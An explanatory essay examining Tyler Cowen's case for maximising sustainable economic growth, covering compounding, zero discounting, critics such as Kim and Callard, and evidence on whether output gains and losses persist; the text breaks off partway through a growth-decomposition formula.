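# Is Economic Output Alone the Right Thing to Maximise?

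## What would it mean to maximise economic output?

Economic output is the value of the goods and services that people produce in a given period. Almost every government wants it to grow, alongside other aims such as better schools and cleaner air. Some economists and philosophers would put growth above nearly all of those other aims. They argue that each year's growth builds on the last, so a society that grows slightly faster now leaves its distant descendants far richer. The best-known statement of this view is *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), a short book by Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University. Cowen later condensed the argument into an essay, *The Case for the Longer Term*. A philosopher, a sociologist and an entrepreneur joined the online debate that followed, Cato Unbound's *The Radicalism of Stubborn Attachments* (2019).

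### Output, levels and growth rates

The usual measure of output is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything a country produces for final use in a year. A loaf of bread counts, but the flour in it is not counted separately. Statisticians strip out price rises, because otherwise inflation would look like growth. GDP leaves out most unpaid work at home, such as cooking or looking after one's own children.

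Maximising economic output could mean maximising total GDP, which measures the size of the economy, or GDP per person, which is total GDP divided by the population and a rough guide to how well people live. The two can grow at different speeds. Joshua Kim, the sociologist in the debate with Cowen, projected that even with growth below 2 per cent a year, US GDP per person would rise from around $60,000 in 2019 to nearly $90,000 in 2050, while total GDP would rise from under $20 trillion to over $35 trillion. GDP per person would grow by about half and total GDP by about three quarters, with the difference due to population growth. A country could therefore meet a target for total output by adding people who are no better off than those already there. GDP per person is the closer fit for Cowen's argument, since he mostly compares standards of living, such as Denmark's today with Denmark's in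 1930.

The level of output is how much a country produces in a year, and the growth rate is the percentage by which that level rises from one year to the next. Figures in Robert Barro's *Recent research on economic growth* show that the two are only loosely related. In 1960 Iraq produced $3,320 per person and South Korea only $883. South Korea then grew by 6.7 per cent a year while Iraq shrank by 2.1 per cent a year. By 1990 South Korea had reached $6,578 per person and Iraq had fallen to $1,783.

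### The arithmetic of compounding

Cowen leans on two examples. In the first, a country adds two percentage points to its yearly growth rate, and after 55.5 years its income is three times what it would otherwise have been. The sum is 1.02 raised to the power 55.5, which comes to 3.0. (That is exact for an economy that would otherwise have stood still. For one already growing at 2 per cent a year, the answer is about 2.9.)

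As a second example, Cowen writes that if the United States had grown one percentage point a year more slowly from 1870 to 1990, it would have ended with Mexico's standard of living. By Barro's figures, American GDP per person, in 1985 dollars, rose from $2,244 to $18,258 over those 120 years, or 1.75 per cent a year. At 0.75 per cent, Barro calculates, it would have reached $5,519, about 30 per cent of the actual figure, and the country would have ranked 37th in the world instead of first.

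Two extra points of growth for 55.5 years and one extra point for 120 years both produce a gap of roughly threefold, because the gap depends on the extra growth multiplied by the years it lasts. A country may not be able to keep up the extra growth for that long. Cowen thinks two more points "by no means a utopian scenario" for many emerging economies, and South Korea grew nearly five points a year faster than the average country for thirty years. Extra growth looks harder to sustain for a country already at the economic frontier. Barro calculates that one extra point a year would have taken the United States to $60,841 per person by 1990, well outside any country's experience, and he allows that it may have been impossible.

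The Mexican comparison is also slightly misleading, because it slows growth in the United States while holding Mexico fixed. Cowen thinks that poor countries gain a great deal from the medicines and production techniques of rich ones, as he explained in Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)* (2018). Slower growth in the United States would probably have made Mexico poorer too, which if anything makes slow growth look worse.

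Economists distinguish two ways in which a change can raise output. A level effect permanently raises output by a fixed proportion without changing its later growth rate. A growth effect raises the growth rate for as long as it lasts. In an economy that grows at 2 per cent a year, suppose one reform immediately raises output by 10 per cent, while another raises the growth rate to 2.5 per cent. Output is higher under the first reform for nearly 20 years. After a century, however, output is 63 per cent higher under the second reform than it would have been without any reform, compared with 10 per cent higher under the first.

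A level effect is still worth having, because ten per cent of an economy that has grown sevenfold is seven times as much money as ten per cent of the original. But Cowen's tripling requires a growth effect that lasts for two generations.

It can take decades to tell which kind of effect a policy has had. Eli Dourado, the entrepreneur in the debate with Cowen, wants cities such as San Francisco to allow denser building, so that more people can work where workers produce most. Output would grow faster while people moved in, then growth would presumably drop back to its old rate, unless bringing more people together also led to more new ideas.

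### What Cowen proposes

Cowen's "Principle of Growth", as a Cato Institute review describes it, is to maximise the rate of sustainable economic growth within limits set by human rights. He does not propose to maximise GDP.

Cowen wants Wealth Plus to grow, a measure of output that adds leisure, household production and the quality of the environment to what GDP counts. If everyone gave up their weekends to work, GDP would rise, but Wealth Plus would rise by less, or fall, because of the lost leisure. The Cato Institute's reviewer thinks "Income Plus" would have been a better name, since wealth is a stock and Cowen means a flow that people produce each year.

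Wealth Plus is a theoretical concept, and no statistical office publishes it. Cowen told Gillespie, in *Tyler Cowen's Gospel of Prosperity*, to think of it as "modified and improved GDP" that for many purposes will behave in the same way. If so, evidence about GDP is a fair guide to Wealth Plus most of the time. The cases where the two part company are the ones where Cowen's target differs from an ordinary growth target, and there he has given no formula for weighing an hour of leisure against a cleaner river. (Rival measures go further, and count things like health directly.)

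Cowen calls growth sustainable if it does not undermine itself through environmental damage, instability or collapse. A boom that ends in ruin therefore doesn't qualify, however fast it was. The Cato Institute's reviewer complains that Cowen leaves the idea largely undefined, and his argument does depend heavily on it.

Cowen also holds that rights rule out some acts even if they would raise long-run growth. His example in the Conversations with Tyler interview is the torture and slaughter of innocent babies. In the essay he calls these rights absolute. In the book they are "nearly absolute", which leaves room for minor cases where honouring a right would require a huge sacrifice. He does not list the rights, and he acknowledges that they serve as a placeholder in the argument.

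Cowen favours a largely capitalist economy in which government pays for public goods, including environmental protection. He supports redistribution where it helps growth, as programmes against malnutrition do, and opposes it where it does harm. He would also spend much less on the elderly and more on the young. Kim agreed that growth should have priority but wanted the costs worked out. He asked why a dollar spent on a community college does so much less for the future than a dollar left to the market. Cowen replied that wise investment in education should also raise growth, so the conflict is smaller than Kim supposes. That is a fair answer, but it means that anyone maximising growth must judge which spending is wise by its effects decades from now. Cowen concedes that economists have a good idea of which policies damage growth but are far less certain which ones will boost it.

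### The Crusonia plant

The proposal draws on an image from Frank Knight, a twentieth-century economist at the University of Chicago. Knight imagined a "Crusonia plant" that keeps growing forever without anyone's help. Cowen likens it to an apple tree whose seeds grow into more apple trees, and he thinks a modern, well-run economy is the nearest real thing. sive.rs' *Stubborn Attachments*, a reader's notes on the book, records his advice: "when in doubt, choose the Crusonia plant". However lovely a plant is, its value is finite if it dies within a month and leaves no seeds, so a plant that never stops yielding must eventually produce more value.

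The reasoning is sound if the plant keeps growing, which is a question of fact, and if the later harvests count in full, which rests on the moral premise that a benefit matters no less because it comes later.

Knight used the plant for a different purpose. According to *Knight's Theories of Socialism and Capital*, a study of his economics, it was a teaching device in a 1944 paper on investment and represented the growth of human capital, which is the health, knowledge and skills that enable people to produce. Knight argued that almost any new investment teaches people something. Machines wear out, but the knowledge of how to make them is used to design their replacements, so it needs no upkeep. He did not believe that knowledge grows at a steady rate, and he doubted that anyone could know the return on an investment beforehand.

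So in Knight's version, knowledge compounds and output rises as a result. Cowen's own explanation is similar. When asked in the Conversations with Tyler interview why gains in output seem to last, he began with new ideas, most of which do not disappear once people have them. Someone could accept this explanation and still conclude that a society should maximise learning or research, and let output follow.

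### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about growth often go wrong because "we should maximise output" can stand for any of these:

1. Output is the final good. More of it is better, even if it brings nothing else.
2. Output is the best means to every good. Whatever people value, a richer society will have more of it.
3. Output is the best practical target. Other things matter, and output may serve some of them badly, but a society that aims at output will do better overall than one that aims at anything else.

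Like almost everyone, Cowen does not believe that output is the final good. He calls himself a pluralist, meaning that he thinks many things are valuable in their own right, including truth, beauty and justice. He doesn't think happiness alone is enough either. When Wiblin asked about a future in which people took wonderful and harmless drugs, Cowen answered that such a life might be no better, because the other values would suffer. The objection that money isn't everything therefore doesn't count against his position.

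Much of what Cowen writes supports the claim that output is the best means to every good. He argues that richer societies produce more creativity and kinder workplaces, and give more people the chance to travel and discover things. These are factual claims, and a single important good that doesn't rise with output would disprove the general claim. Cowen himself gives a possible example when he admits that growth may not be good for animals, given factory farming and the spread of human settlement.

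The claim about the best practical target can hold despite exceptions like that. A review from the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) makes the modest case that GDP per person is not all there is to life, but is closely correlated with health, longevity and literacy. In his review of *Stubborn Attachments*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) similarly summarises Cowen's argument as saying that we should care much more about people in the distant future, and that promoting growth is a robust way to help them.

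However, a practical target can also fail, because people don't always achieve something by aiming at it. Agnes Callard, the philosopher who debated Cowen, named Socrates, Vermeer and Newton as people who contributed greatly to growth without being especially interested in it. Cowen had doubts about Vermeer but accepted her wider point that people with other motives may well do more good than people who set out to maximise it.

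### Who argues for growth, and who objects

Among Cowen's allies, Dourado finds the ethical importance of growth so obvious that he wonders why moral philosophers have neglected it, and he thinks the United States could grow far faster than it does. Another ally, the development economist Lant Pritchett, argues that in poor countries national growth reduces poverty far more than programmes aimed at the poor. Critics make three main objections. First, health, education and productivity also reinforce one another, so output may not be the only thing that compounds, or the best thing to target. Second, some social goods rise and fall instead of growing, and a society that watches only its output could miss a decline in them. Third, war or collapse could end the compounding, which is why Wiblin, in the Conversations with Tyler interview, asked Cowen why he would work on raising the growth rate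 instead of making sure that it never goes to zero. Cowen answered that the word "sustainable" already covers this, and that growth and stability usually go together. But he names a related worry as the weakest point of his book, which is that progress may be mean-reverting and its improvements only temporary.

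## Why single out output as the thing to maximise?

Cowen's argument has moral premises, which no statistics could settle, and factual ones, which economic history could refute. In order, it runs roughly like this:

1. Nearly every policy makes some people better off and others worse off, so anyone who judges policies needs a way to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. (Mostly factual, though it assumes that we ought to weigh them at all.)
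2. Life in a much richer society is better for nearly everyone. (Factual about how people live, moral about what makes a life better.)
3. Growth compounds, so a society that grows slightly faster for long enough becomes much richer. (Factual.)
4. A benefit does not matter less because it comes later. (Moral.)
5. Therefore a lasting rise in the growth rate outweighs a one-off gain, as long as it violates nobody's rights. (The conclusion, with a moral proviso.)

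### Weighing gains against losses

Economists call a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off a Pareto improvement. Hardly any real policies are Pareto improvements, as Cowen remarked in the Conversations with Tyler interview. Usually someone like John wants more equal incomes, someone like Cecilia doesn't, and one of them has to lose. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of turning individual rankings into a ranking for society can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions, and Amartya Sen proved a related result. Some readers conclude from these proofs that there is no rational way to choose between John's preference and Cecilia's.

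Cowen tries to avoid the problem by starting with an easy case. Almost everyone would be better off living in Denmark than in Burkina Faso, or in the United States than in Albania, and migrants seem to agree. If a society three to five times as rich is plainly better, then so are the policies that lead to it, namely those that raise the growth rate and keep it high. An extra percentage point of growth a year takes more than a century to produce a gap that large.

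Some people lose from this and different people gain, so it isn't a Pareto improvement, even over time. If a government cuts pensions to fund research, today's pensioners lose, and most of the winners haven't been born. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) partly prompted Cowen's book, raised a further difficulty. Almost any policy changes when people meet and conceive children, and therefore who is born. In Parfit's example, a society buries nuclear waste, which kills millions of people generations later. Those people would never have existed if the society had chosen differently, so it is hard to say that the policy made them worse off. Cowen answers that a safer policy leads to far more good overall, whoever enjoys it, though he concedes that there is something "oddly collectivist" about judging that way.

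So Cowen is still adding up gains and losses across people. He claims that long growth produces such large gains that almost any reasonable way of adding gives the same answer. That is plausible when comparing Denmark with Burkina Faso, but less obvious when comparing two futures that are both richer than today's Denmark, because there is no migration between them to show which one people prefer.

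### Counting later benefits in full

A discount rate on well-being is the yearly rate at which a benefit counts for less because it comes later. At a zero rate, later benefits keep their full weight, as Cowen explains in *Caring about the Distant Future* (2007). Even ordinary-looking rates have large effects over centuries. At 5 per cent a year, a life 500 years from now counts for 1 divided by 1.05 to the power 500, or about one 39-billionth, of a life today. A government that applied this rate to lives would have to save one person now even if everyone on Earth died in 2526 as a result. At 1 per cent, one life today counts as much as about 145 lives in 500 years, or a million in nearly 1,400 years.

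Cowen and Parfit made the same point in a joint paper, which Cowen quotes in *What is the Correct Intergenerational Discount Rate?* (2001). They imagined someone who learns at 21 that he will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra wanted more dessert one evening. In the Conversations with Tyler interview, Cowen went further and said that at a discount rate of 5 or 7 per cent, a nickel today can be worth more than the existence of the entire world some centuries from now. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the world contains ten billion people and each life is worth $4 million, a figure Cowen uses elsewhere. At 7 per cent, losing them all counts for less than five cents today if it happens more than about 610 years from now.

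Some policies already ignore discounting. Arrow pointed out that governments require nuclear waste stores to have only a tiny chance of rupturing within ten thousand years. That requirement would be odd if deaths more than a few hundred years away had almost no weight.

None of this means that a company should stop discounting its cash flow. Millner and Heal (2021), in *Choosing the Future*, describe two main ways to choose a discount rate for public projects, one based on market prices and the other on ethics. The ethical approach often uses a formula named after the economist Frank Ramsey:

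r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate on consumption, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. δ is the rate of pure time preference, which discounts well-being merely because it comes later. Cowen wants δ to be zero or close to it. If g is 2 per cent and η is 1, a government with no pure time preference would still discount consumption at 2 per cent a year. Uncertain benefits should also count for less, but Cowen treats that as discounting for risk.

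His main reason for setting δ at zero is an analogy with distance. We don't think people matter less because they live far away, so he sees no reason why they should matter less because they live later. Suppose astronauts leave Earth at close to the speed of light and return 500 years later, having aged only a few years. Should mission control take less care over their safety because the ship is faster? Discounted at 5 per cent a year, their lives on return would count for one 39-billionth of ours.

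Econlib's *How important is economic growth and can we do much about it* supports the same conclusion with an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. If you had to choose policies without knowing which of the hundreds of billions of present and future people you would be, you would hardly want to discount the later ones. This illustrates impartiality between generations well, but it assumes that we should be impartial, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks we owe more to our own generation.

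The 2001 paper has a more technical argument. People may discount benefits within their own lives because they dislike waiting, but they do no waiting before they are born. Suppose a government therefore discounts only the years in which the beneficiary is alive. In 2000 it can fund either old-age insurance, which will give 110 units of well-being in 2020 to someone already living, or safer waste disposal, which will give 100 units in 2020 to someone born in 2010. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the insurance is discounted over twenty years and is worth 41 units, while the waste disposal is discounted over ten and is worth 61. The government chooses waste disposal, but in 2020 it wishes it had chosen the insurance, which would have given 110 units instead of 100.

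Cowen argues that the discount rate must be the same within lives as between them to avoid such reversals, so if it is zero before birth, it must be zero throughout. He admits that this argument isn't conclusive. Someone could keep a positive rate throughout by denying that discounting has anything to do with waiting.

There is still a serious case for some discounting. In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen writes that moral philosophers broadly agree that δ should be zero, but he suspects they have neglected agent-relative reasons, which depend on who is acting. A mother, for example, has a reason to feed her own baby first. People alive today may likewise owe more to their children than to descendants twenty generations away. This would also deal with the case of the astronauts, since they are our contemporaries whenever they return.

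A discount rate of 5 per cent a year is much harder to defend on these grounds. Mogensen reports Parfit's objection that weaker ties give us no reason to discount grave harms. Parfit's example, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, was accidental deaths from escaped radiation, and it does seem wrong to inflict those on strangers, whatever century they live in. Ties also stop weakening at some point. Someone born in 1,000 years is hardly more of a stranger than someone born in 500, but a constant discount rate keeps reducing the weight of people's claims the later they are born.

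A different worry is that zero discounting would require too much sacrifice from people now. A dollar invested at 5 per cent becomes more than $130 in a century, so in theory each generation should live on very little for the sake of the next. Rawls was suspicious of growth partly because he feared that saving for it would impoverish the first generation. Cowen replies that how much we must save depends on how much good the saving does. While returns on extra investment are low, the obligation is weaker, and freeing up innovation should come first.

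Cowen also says that the rate need not be exactly zero, and the arithmetic bears him out. Take an economy that produces 100 units a year and grows at 2 per cent. Compare a one-off gift of 50 units with a reform that permanently raises growth to 2.1 per cent. The extra output from the reform adds up to more than 50 in the 27th year. After that it keeps accumulating without limit, so if nobody discounts, no one-off gift can match it in the end. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, however, all the extra output from now to eternity counts for only 121 units, and a gift of 122 would be better. Any rate below the growth rate leaves the total unlimited. (This calculation flatters growth, because it treats a unit of output as equally valuable to everyone, however rich, and assumes that faster growth never ends.)

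The same reasoning affects how Cowen would rank the harms of climate change. In an earlier version of his book, he suggests that we should worry more about repeated storms that keep holding back growth than about the one-time cost of moving coastal towns. He means this as an illustration and doesn't try to settle the climate science.

In his experience, few people apply a low discount rate consistently. Many supporters of public spending like a low rate when the money is for schools or the environment, but they also favour redistribution that slows growth. Many people on the right prefer the higher rates found in markets, but worry about the long run when the subject is redistribution.

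### How other values strengthen the case

Cowen thinks his pluralism strengthens the case for growth. He calls himself, half in jest, a "two-thirds utilitarian" because he looks first at human well-being but lets other values override it. In his Cato Unbound essay, he argues that a strict utilitarian has only modest reasons to want more wealth once people are comfortable. He thinks a pluralist has much stronger reasons, because growth also brings more of the other things pluralists value, including a way out of the place and class people were born into.

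Pluralism also makes small differences hard to judge, so large ones matter more. Suppose we consider Beethoven and Mozart roughly equal, and someone discovers another two-minute piano piece by Beethoven. Few people would feel obliged to rank Beethoven higher. Cowen calls this the Principle of Roughness and applies it to policy. If a health programme and an anti-poverty programme seem about equally good, learning that one costs $1,000 less than expected doesn't settle which to choose, but a saving of $100 billion would. Given enough time, growth produces differences large enough to settle such comparisons.

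This works only if growth brings more of most things people value, or at least doesn't take away much of the rest. Comment's *The Elusive Common Good*, a critical review of the book, argues that growth alone will not serve all of these values adequately, and that Cowen's measure of output keeps changing as he adds to it.

Cowen's treatment of Kerala shows why that matters. Sen argued that people's opportunities in life often matter more than their income, and pointed to Kerala, an Indian state with relatively good health and education despite low incomes. Cowen replies that health benefits count towards Wealth Plus, so Kerala is richer than the usual statistics imply. But if every good outcome counts as wealth, then wealth brings good outcomes by definition, and we learn nothing about ordinary output from the second premise of the argument. Cowen has a stronger case when he makes claims that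 could turn out false. He says that Kerala depends heavily on money from its workers in the Gulf states, and that without growth in the ordinary sense its health and schooling are unlikely to look so impressive in fifty or a hundred years.

### Why he wants a rule

Cowen doesn't want governments to decide case by case whether growth is worth it. Philosophers distinguish act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its results, from rule utilitarianism, which tells people to follow the rules that have the best results. The standard objection to rule utilitarianism is that it reduces to act utilitarianism, because anyone who cares about results should break a rule whenever breaking it would do more good.

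Cowen replies that every departure from the growth rule causes an enormous loss to the distant future. Wiblin pointed out that if the loss is so large, someone who judged each case separately would also choose growth, and the rule would add nothing. Cowen granted that this may well be true.

A better defence is that exceptions add up. A measure that trims growth by a tenth of a point for one year leaves output about a tenth of a per cent lower from then on. Nobody would notice the loss, and the measure might do visible good straight away. But if a government finds such a measure worthwhile every year for a century, output ends up 9 per cent lower than it would have been. Cowen also stresses how easily people deceive themselves, and he wants political principles that can withstand it. A firm rule helps, although people can also deceive themselves about which policies raise growth.

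For private life, his rule mostly matches the ordinary advice to work hard, save and look after one's family. He also uses it to explain why parents may favour their own children while governments must be impartial, since an economy probably grows fastest when both behave that way. The rule doesn't require everyone to give up a career to help the poor. He thinks some people should make large sacrifices, but if everyone did, nobody would be left to keep the economy running.

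### Why make rich descendants richer?

Joshua Kim agrees with Cowen about compounding, but asks why poor people today should give anything up to make our grandchildren even richer if growth will make them much richer than we are even under mediocre policies. Kim projects that US output per person will reach about $90,000 in 2050; an extra percentage point of growth each year would raise that to about $122,000. He would rather spread some of today's wealth more evenly, for example through a minimum wage of $15 an hour, and is willing to pay more for his meals and his children's care as a result.

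In the earlier version of the book, Cowen replies that even someone who cares only about the very poor should favour growth if they take a long enough view. A society can divide its wealth equally once, but the next generation won't have comparable wealth to divide, because people will have less reason to work and invest. He would therefore redistribute only up to the point that maximises sustainable growth, which might mean more redistribution than happens now.

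To show how much poor countries gain from growth in rich ones, Cowen cites the economist Elhanan Helpman's summary of a study. In it, a permanent increase in research spending across 21 industrial countries raises output in less-developed countries by 10.6 per cent on average. Migrants gain more directly: Cowen estimates that a typical migrant from rural Mexico to the United States goes from earning $2 a day to $10 an hour or more. He fears that a larger welfare state makes voters less willing to admit such migrants. In his replies to Kim, he says that the relevant unit is the whole world, where income inequality has been falling for decades.

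These are good reasons to doubt that radical redistribution would help the poor for long, but Kim was proposing something much milder. Cowen's own logic can also lead to conclusions that most people wouldn't accept. In an example he gives himself, the rich earn 8 per cent a year on their wealth, the poor earn 1 per cent, and a fifth of the gains to the rich eventually reaches the poor. A fifth of 8 per cent is 1.6 per cent, so in the long run the poor would do better if the rich held their money. Cowen doesn't endorse large transfers to the rich, because they may violate rights and because extreme inequality may slow growth, but he thinks the example shifts the burden of proof.

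The percentages don't show how long the poor would have to wait. If the rich take $100 from the poor and reinvest whatever doesn't trickle down, the poor need about 30 years to receive as much as they would have had by keeping the money, and many of the people who lost it will have died by then.

Zero discounting doesn't answer Kim either. He is asking whether a benefit matters more when it goes to someone poorer, and on present trends the poorer people are the ones alive now. This doesn't require Cowen to count future people for less because they come later. Cowen separates discounting for wealth from discounting for time. He accepts that an extra dollar usually does less for a richer person, but he argues that discount rates handle this properly only for very small changes in someone's wealth, and growth over generations brings large ones. That is a fair point about the method, but it doesn't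 show that tripling the income of someone who already has $90,000 should come before helping someone on the minimum wage.

Kim asked how the growth principle would change his existing political views. Eli Dourado thought this was going about ethics backwards, and replied that someone who accepts the premises and the reasoning should accept the conclusion, however awkward. But Kim had found that the conclusion needs another premise, about how much priority the poor should have.

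### Can one life make up for another?

Agnes Callard objects to adding lives together. Cowen thinks we should spend somewhat less on prolonging the lives of the old, partly because of a question the economist Julius Margolis asked him in a job interview in 1986: why don't we value human lives at replacement cost? Nobody should spend $800,000 to save a house when a builder could put up a perfect copy for $500,000. Economists estimate that a life is worth about $4 million, based on what people will pay to avoid risks, yet a government might bring about another life for $10,000 by subsidising births. Cowen doesn't conclude that a life is worth only $10,000, but he thinks a new life makes up for some of the value lost when another ends.

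Callard replies to Margolis that one human being cannot replace another the way one house can. A new child is no substitute for one who has died, even if it is good that the new child exists. Following Kant, she holds that people have a dignity rather than a price.

Cowen replied that if we cannot compare the value of different lives on a common scale, we cannot rank one state of society above another, and that if we can, compounding growth determines the ranking.

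Callard rejected the choice. Her students would learn more if she read drafts of all their papers, but she reads only a one-page outline from each student and then meets them to discuss it. She has decided she owes them this much, without comparing the value of one student's mind with another's. A government could similarly ask how much medical care it owes each person.

Her reply shows that a government can set a budget without putting a price on lives, but not how large the budget should be. A government that owes everyone care, schooling and protection may not be able to afford them all. But this threatens Cowen's growth principle less than it seems to, because he already maximises growth only within the limits of human rights. He was asked in the Conversations with Tyler interview whether people might have a right to be helped when they would otherwise die, and he left the question open.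 If they do have this right, much public spending becomes an obligation that a society must meet before it starts to maximise growth.

On spending for the elderly, Callard's argument is stronger than Cowen's. She points out that his reasoning is about the years someone has left, so it should count against a treatment that gives a 20-year-old one more year before it counts against one that gives a 90-year-old two. She adds that young people may take more risks, and contribute more to the economy, if they know that someone will look after them in old age. Whether they do is a factual question about growth, and Cowen's argument about the value of lives doesn't settle it.

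### A radical premise and a familiar conclusion

In *A Strange Argument for the Commonplace* (2019), her opening essay for Cato Unbound, Callard also objects that Cowen starts from a radical premise and ends up recommending the world we already have. She traces this to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued that if we must save a child drowning in front of us, we must also give most of what we own to save children far away. When Callard put the argument to her nine-year-old son, he gave his life savings of about $50 to Oxfam and was appalled that she wouldn't do the same.

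Cowen accepts that distance doesn't matter, and adds that time doesn't either. It follows that almost everyone we could help lives in the future, and growth is the way to help them. Even buying a cinema ticket supports an economy that will enrich people not yet born. But we know very little about those people. Callard compares us to someone choosing a gift for a teenager last seen as a toddler. She thinks that because we can't tell what would help future people, Cowen can only advise us to carry on roughly as we are.

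Cowen denied this, writing in the exchange that there is "simply no reason" to think the status quo already maximises sustainable growth, and that neither main US party supports his plan to move spending from the old to the young. He also argues that we can prepare for a future we can't foresee, because good institutions are likely to help in many possible futures. Where policy is uncertain, he would back the idea most likely to be right, even if it has only a 2 per cent chance and the alternatives have 1 per cent each.

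In his book he concedes that even trivial acts have unpredictable effects centuries later, but he thinks some stakes are large enough to act on. For example, he says we should stop a terrorist from detonating a nuclear bomb in Manhattan, even though saving the city will change who is born and might lead to another Hitler. Callard called this example the exception that proves the rule, since it is about avoiding a disaster rather than building something better.

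Dourado proposed relaxing safety rules for new technologies, admitting many more immigrants to rich countries, paying for much more basic research, and abolishing tariffs and other protections for particular industries. Hanson suggested changes to politics, such as twenty-year terms in Congress and laws that let people bind themselves far in advance. He reasons that people are more patient when they compare two distant dates than when one of them is today.

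None of that is the status quo. Ignorance of the future doesn't favour leaving things alone either, because we know no more about the distant effects of present policy than about those of any other. Callard is right, though, that zero discounting alone doesn't produce lists like these. They also depend on beliefs about what raises growth and for how long, so someone could accept every moral premise in Cowen's argument and still think most of the items would fail.

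## Do gains in output last once they are made?

Cowen's premise that growth compounds would fail if output drifted back after every advance. A reform that made a country 10 per cent richer would then benefit it for some years but do little after that, however much weight future people deserve.

### Why gains might last

The main reason to expect gains to last, which Knight and Cowen gave, is that most new ideas survive. People can also share ideas, which economists call non-rival. Only one farmer can plant a given bag of seed, but any number of farmers can use the same method of rotating crops, and so can their grandchildren.

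Cowen admits that societies sometimes lose ideas. *Growing, Shrinking, and Long-Run Economic Performance* (Broadberry and Wallis, 2025) gives the example of ironworkers in northern China under the Song dynasty, who smelted iron with coke seven hundred years before Abraham Darby rediscovered the method in England. Productivity can also fall while people still know how to make things, for instance if trade shrinks. In Holland, productivity rose by 0.64 per cent a year between 1540 and 1620, faster than in Britain at any time in the eighteenth or nineteenth century. It then fell steeply until 1665 and hardly rose after that, so there was no overall upward trend between 1540 and 1800.

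As evidence that gains last, Cowen said in the Conversations with Tyler interview that countries which did well several hundred years ago tend to do well now. He mentioned one paper in which a region's prosperity in the year 500 helps to predict its prosperity today. But a region can stay ahead because of its harbours, or because of its culture, which Cowen considers one of the keys to growth, so this evidence doesn't show that the gain from a particular reform or invention lasts.

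### Does a shock to output fade or stay?

Suppose a recession leaves output 5 per cent below its expected path. The economy might grow unusually fast for a few years and return to that path, or it might resume its usual growth from the lower level and stay 5 per cent below the path permanently. Similarly, after a boom, output might return to its expected path or stay above it permanently.

The simplest way to write this down is

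gap this year = ρ × gap last year + new shock

where the gap is the distance between output and its trend. If ρ is 0.8, about a third of a shock is left after five years and a tenth after ten. If ρ is 1, none of it ever fades, and statisticians say that output has a unit root. Wiblin told Cowen that he had met this idea as a student and been startled by it. If output has a unit root, small disturbances today could still matter in hundreds of thousands of years.

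Until the early 1980s, most economists assumed that output returns to a steady trend after a recession. In 1982, Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser tested long American data series and could not reject a unit root in most of them. One of the series was real gross national product (GNP), a measure similar to GDP that counts what a country's residents earn at home and abroad. Many economists concluded that most changes in output are permanent.

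However, failing to reject a unit root does not show that one exists. Rudebusch (1993), in *The Uncertain Unit Root in Real GNP*, fitted two models to American output per person from 1948 to 1988. In one, output always returns to a steady trend, and 85 per cent of a shock has gone after five years. In the other, output has a unit root, and a shock lasts and grows to about 1.6 times its original size. Both models fitted the data well. Rudebusch then simulated 10,000 histories from each model and ran a standard unit-root test on each history. The result was at least as unfavourable to the unit root as the real one in 15 per cent of the histories from the unit-root model, and at least as favourable in 22 per cent of those from the trend model. These percentages are too high to rule out either model.

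In *How Big is the Random Walk in GNP?*, Cochrane (1988) compared the variance of changes in American output over one year and over twenty years. If every shock is permanent, the shocks add up, and the twenty-year variance is about twenty times the one-year variance. If shocks fade, it is much smaller than that. Cochrane found that output tends to return towards its trend over long periods. He argued that earlier researchers had missed this because they chose models that were good at forecasting the next period, and such models can be poor guides to the next twenty years.

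In *International Evidence on the Size of the Random Walk in Output*, Cogley (1990) applied the method to nine rich countries from 1871 to 1985 and found such stable long-term growth only in the United States. Even in the United States, according to *On the Existence and Interpretation of the "Unit Root" in U.S. GNP*, output per person returned to trend over the previous century as a whole, but shocks after the Second World War were much more persistent.

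One problem is that these tests combine very different shocks. The gain from a new engine should last, while the gain from a pre-election spending spree should fade. *Univariate vs. Multivariate Forecasts of GNP Growth and Stock Returns* provides some evidence for this kind of split. It finds that changes in output that leave consumption unchanged are almost entirely temporary, which makes sense if households cut their spending only when they expect to be poorer for a long time.

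Cowen's argument requires only that the gains from new ideas and better institutions last, not that the effects of every shock do. It could still hold if output always returned to its trend, because the trend itself rises. In that case, later generations would gain little from a temporary boom but a great deal from a reform that raised the trend.

### Losses last too

If gains persist, losses probably do as well. Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, studied a large set of rich and poor countries and found that the output lost in financial crises, and in some kinds of political crisis, mostly stays lost. They found that output partly rebounded after civil wars but did not rebound significantly after financial crises. Mueller (2012), in *Growth Dynamics*, showed that they had coded the civil wars wrongly. With the coding corrected, the average civil war reduces output by 18 per cent,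 more than any other crisis in their study.

Some losses of output grow with time. Channel Africa's *Armed conflicts inflict deeper economic damage than financial crises* reports on an International Monetary Fund study of conflicts in 194 countries since 1946, which found a typical loss of 3 per cent immediately, 7 per cent within five years and about 11 per cent after ten.

Rich countries also suffer lasting losses. *Hysteresis and Business Cycles*, by Cerra, Fatás and Saxena, points out that output in advanced economies stayed far below its earlier trend for over a decade after the 2008 financial crisis. A return to normal growth after a slump, which Strange Loop Canon's *Book Review* of *Stubborn Attachments* stresses as a condition of Cowen's plan, isn't enough to recover the lost output. If an economy that usually grows by 2 per cent a year shrinks by 5 per cent in a bad year, it falls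 7 per cent below its old path. If it then goes back to growing at 2 per cent, it will stay 7 per cent below that path forever. To catch up within five years, it would have to grow by about 3.5 per cent a year.

A recession can lower output permanently even if nobody forgets how to do anything, because fewer people are using what they know. Furlanetto, Lepetit and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Hysteresis Effects*, studied recessions caused by permanent falls in demand. Employment and investment stayed permanently lower, but output per worker hardly changed. Some people who lost their jobs were out of work for a long time and others stopped looking, with the least productive workers suffering most.

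This makes avoiding losses as valuable as making gains. Preventing a crisis that would permanently reduce output by 5 per cent is worth about as much in the long run as raising the growth rate by half a percentage point for ten years.

### How rich countries pulled ahead

Broadberry and Wallis think that economists have paid too much attention to growing and too little to shrinking. They split a country's long-run growth into two parts:

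long-run growth = (share of years with growth × average growth in those years) + (share of years with shrinking × average change in those years)

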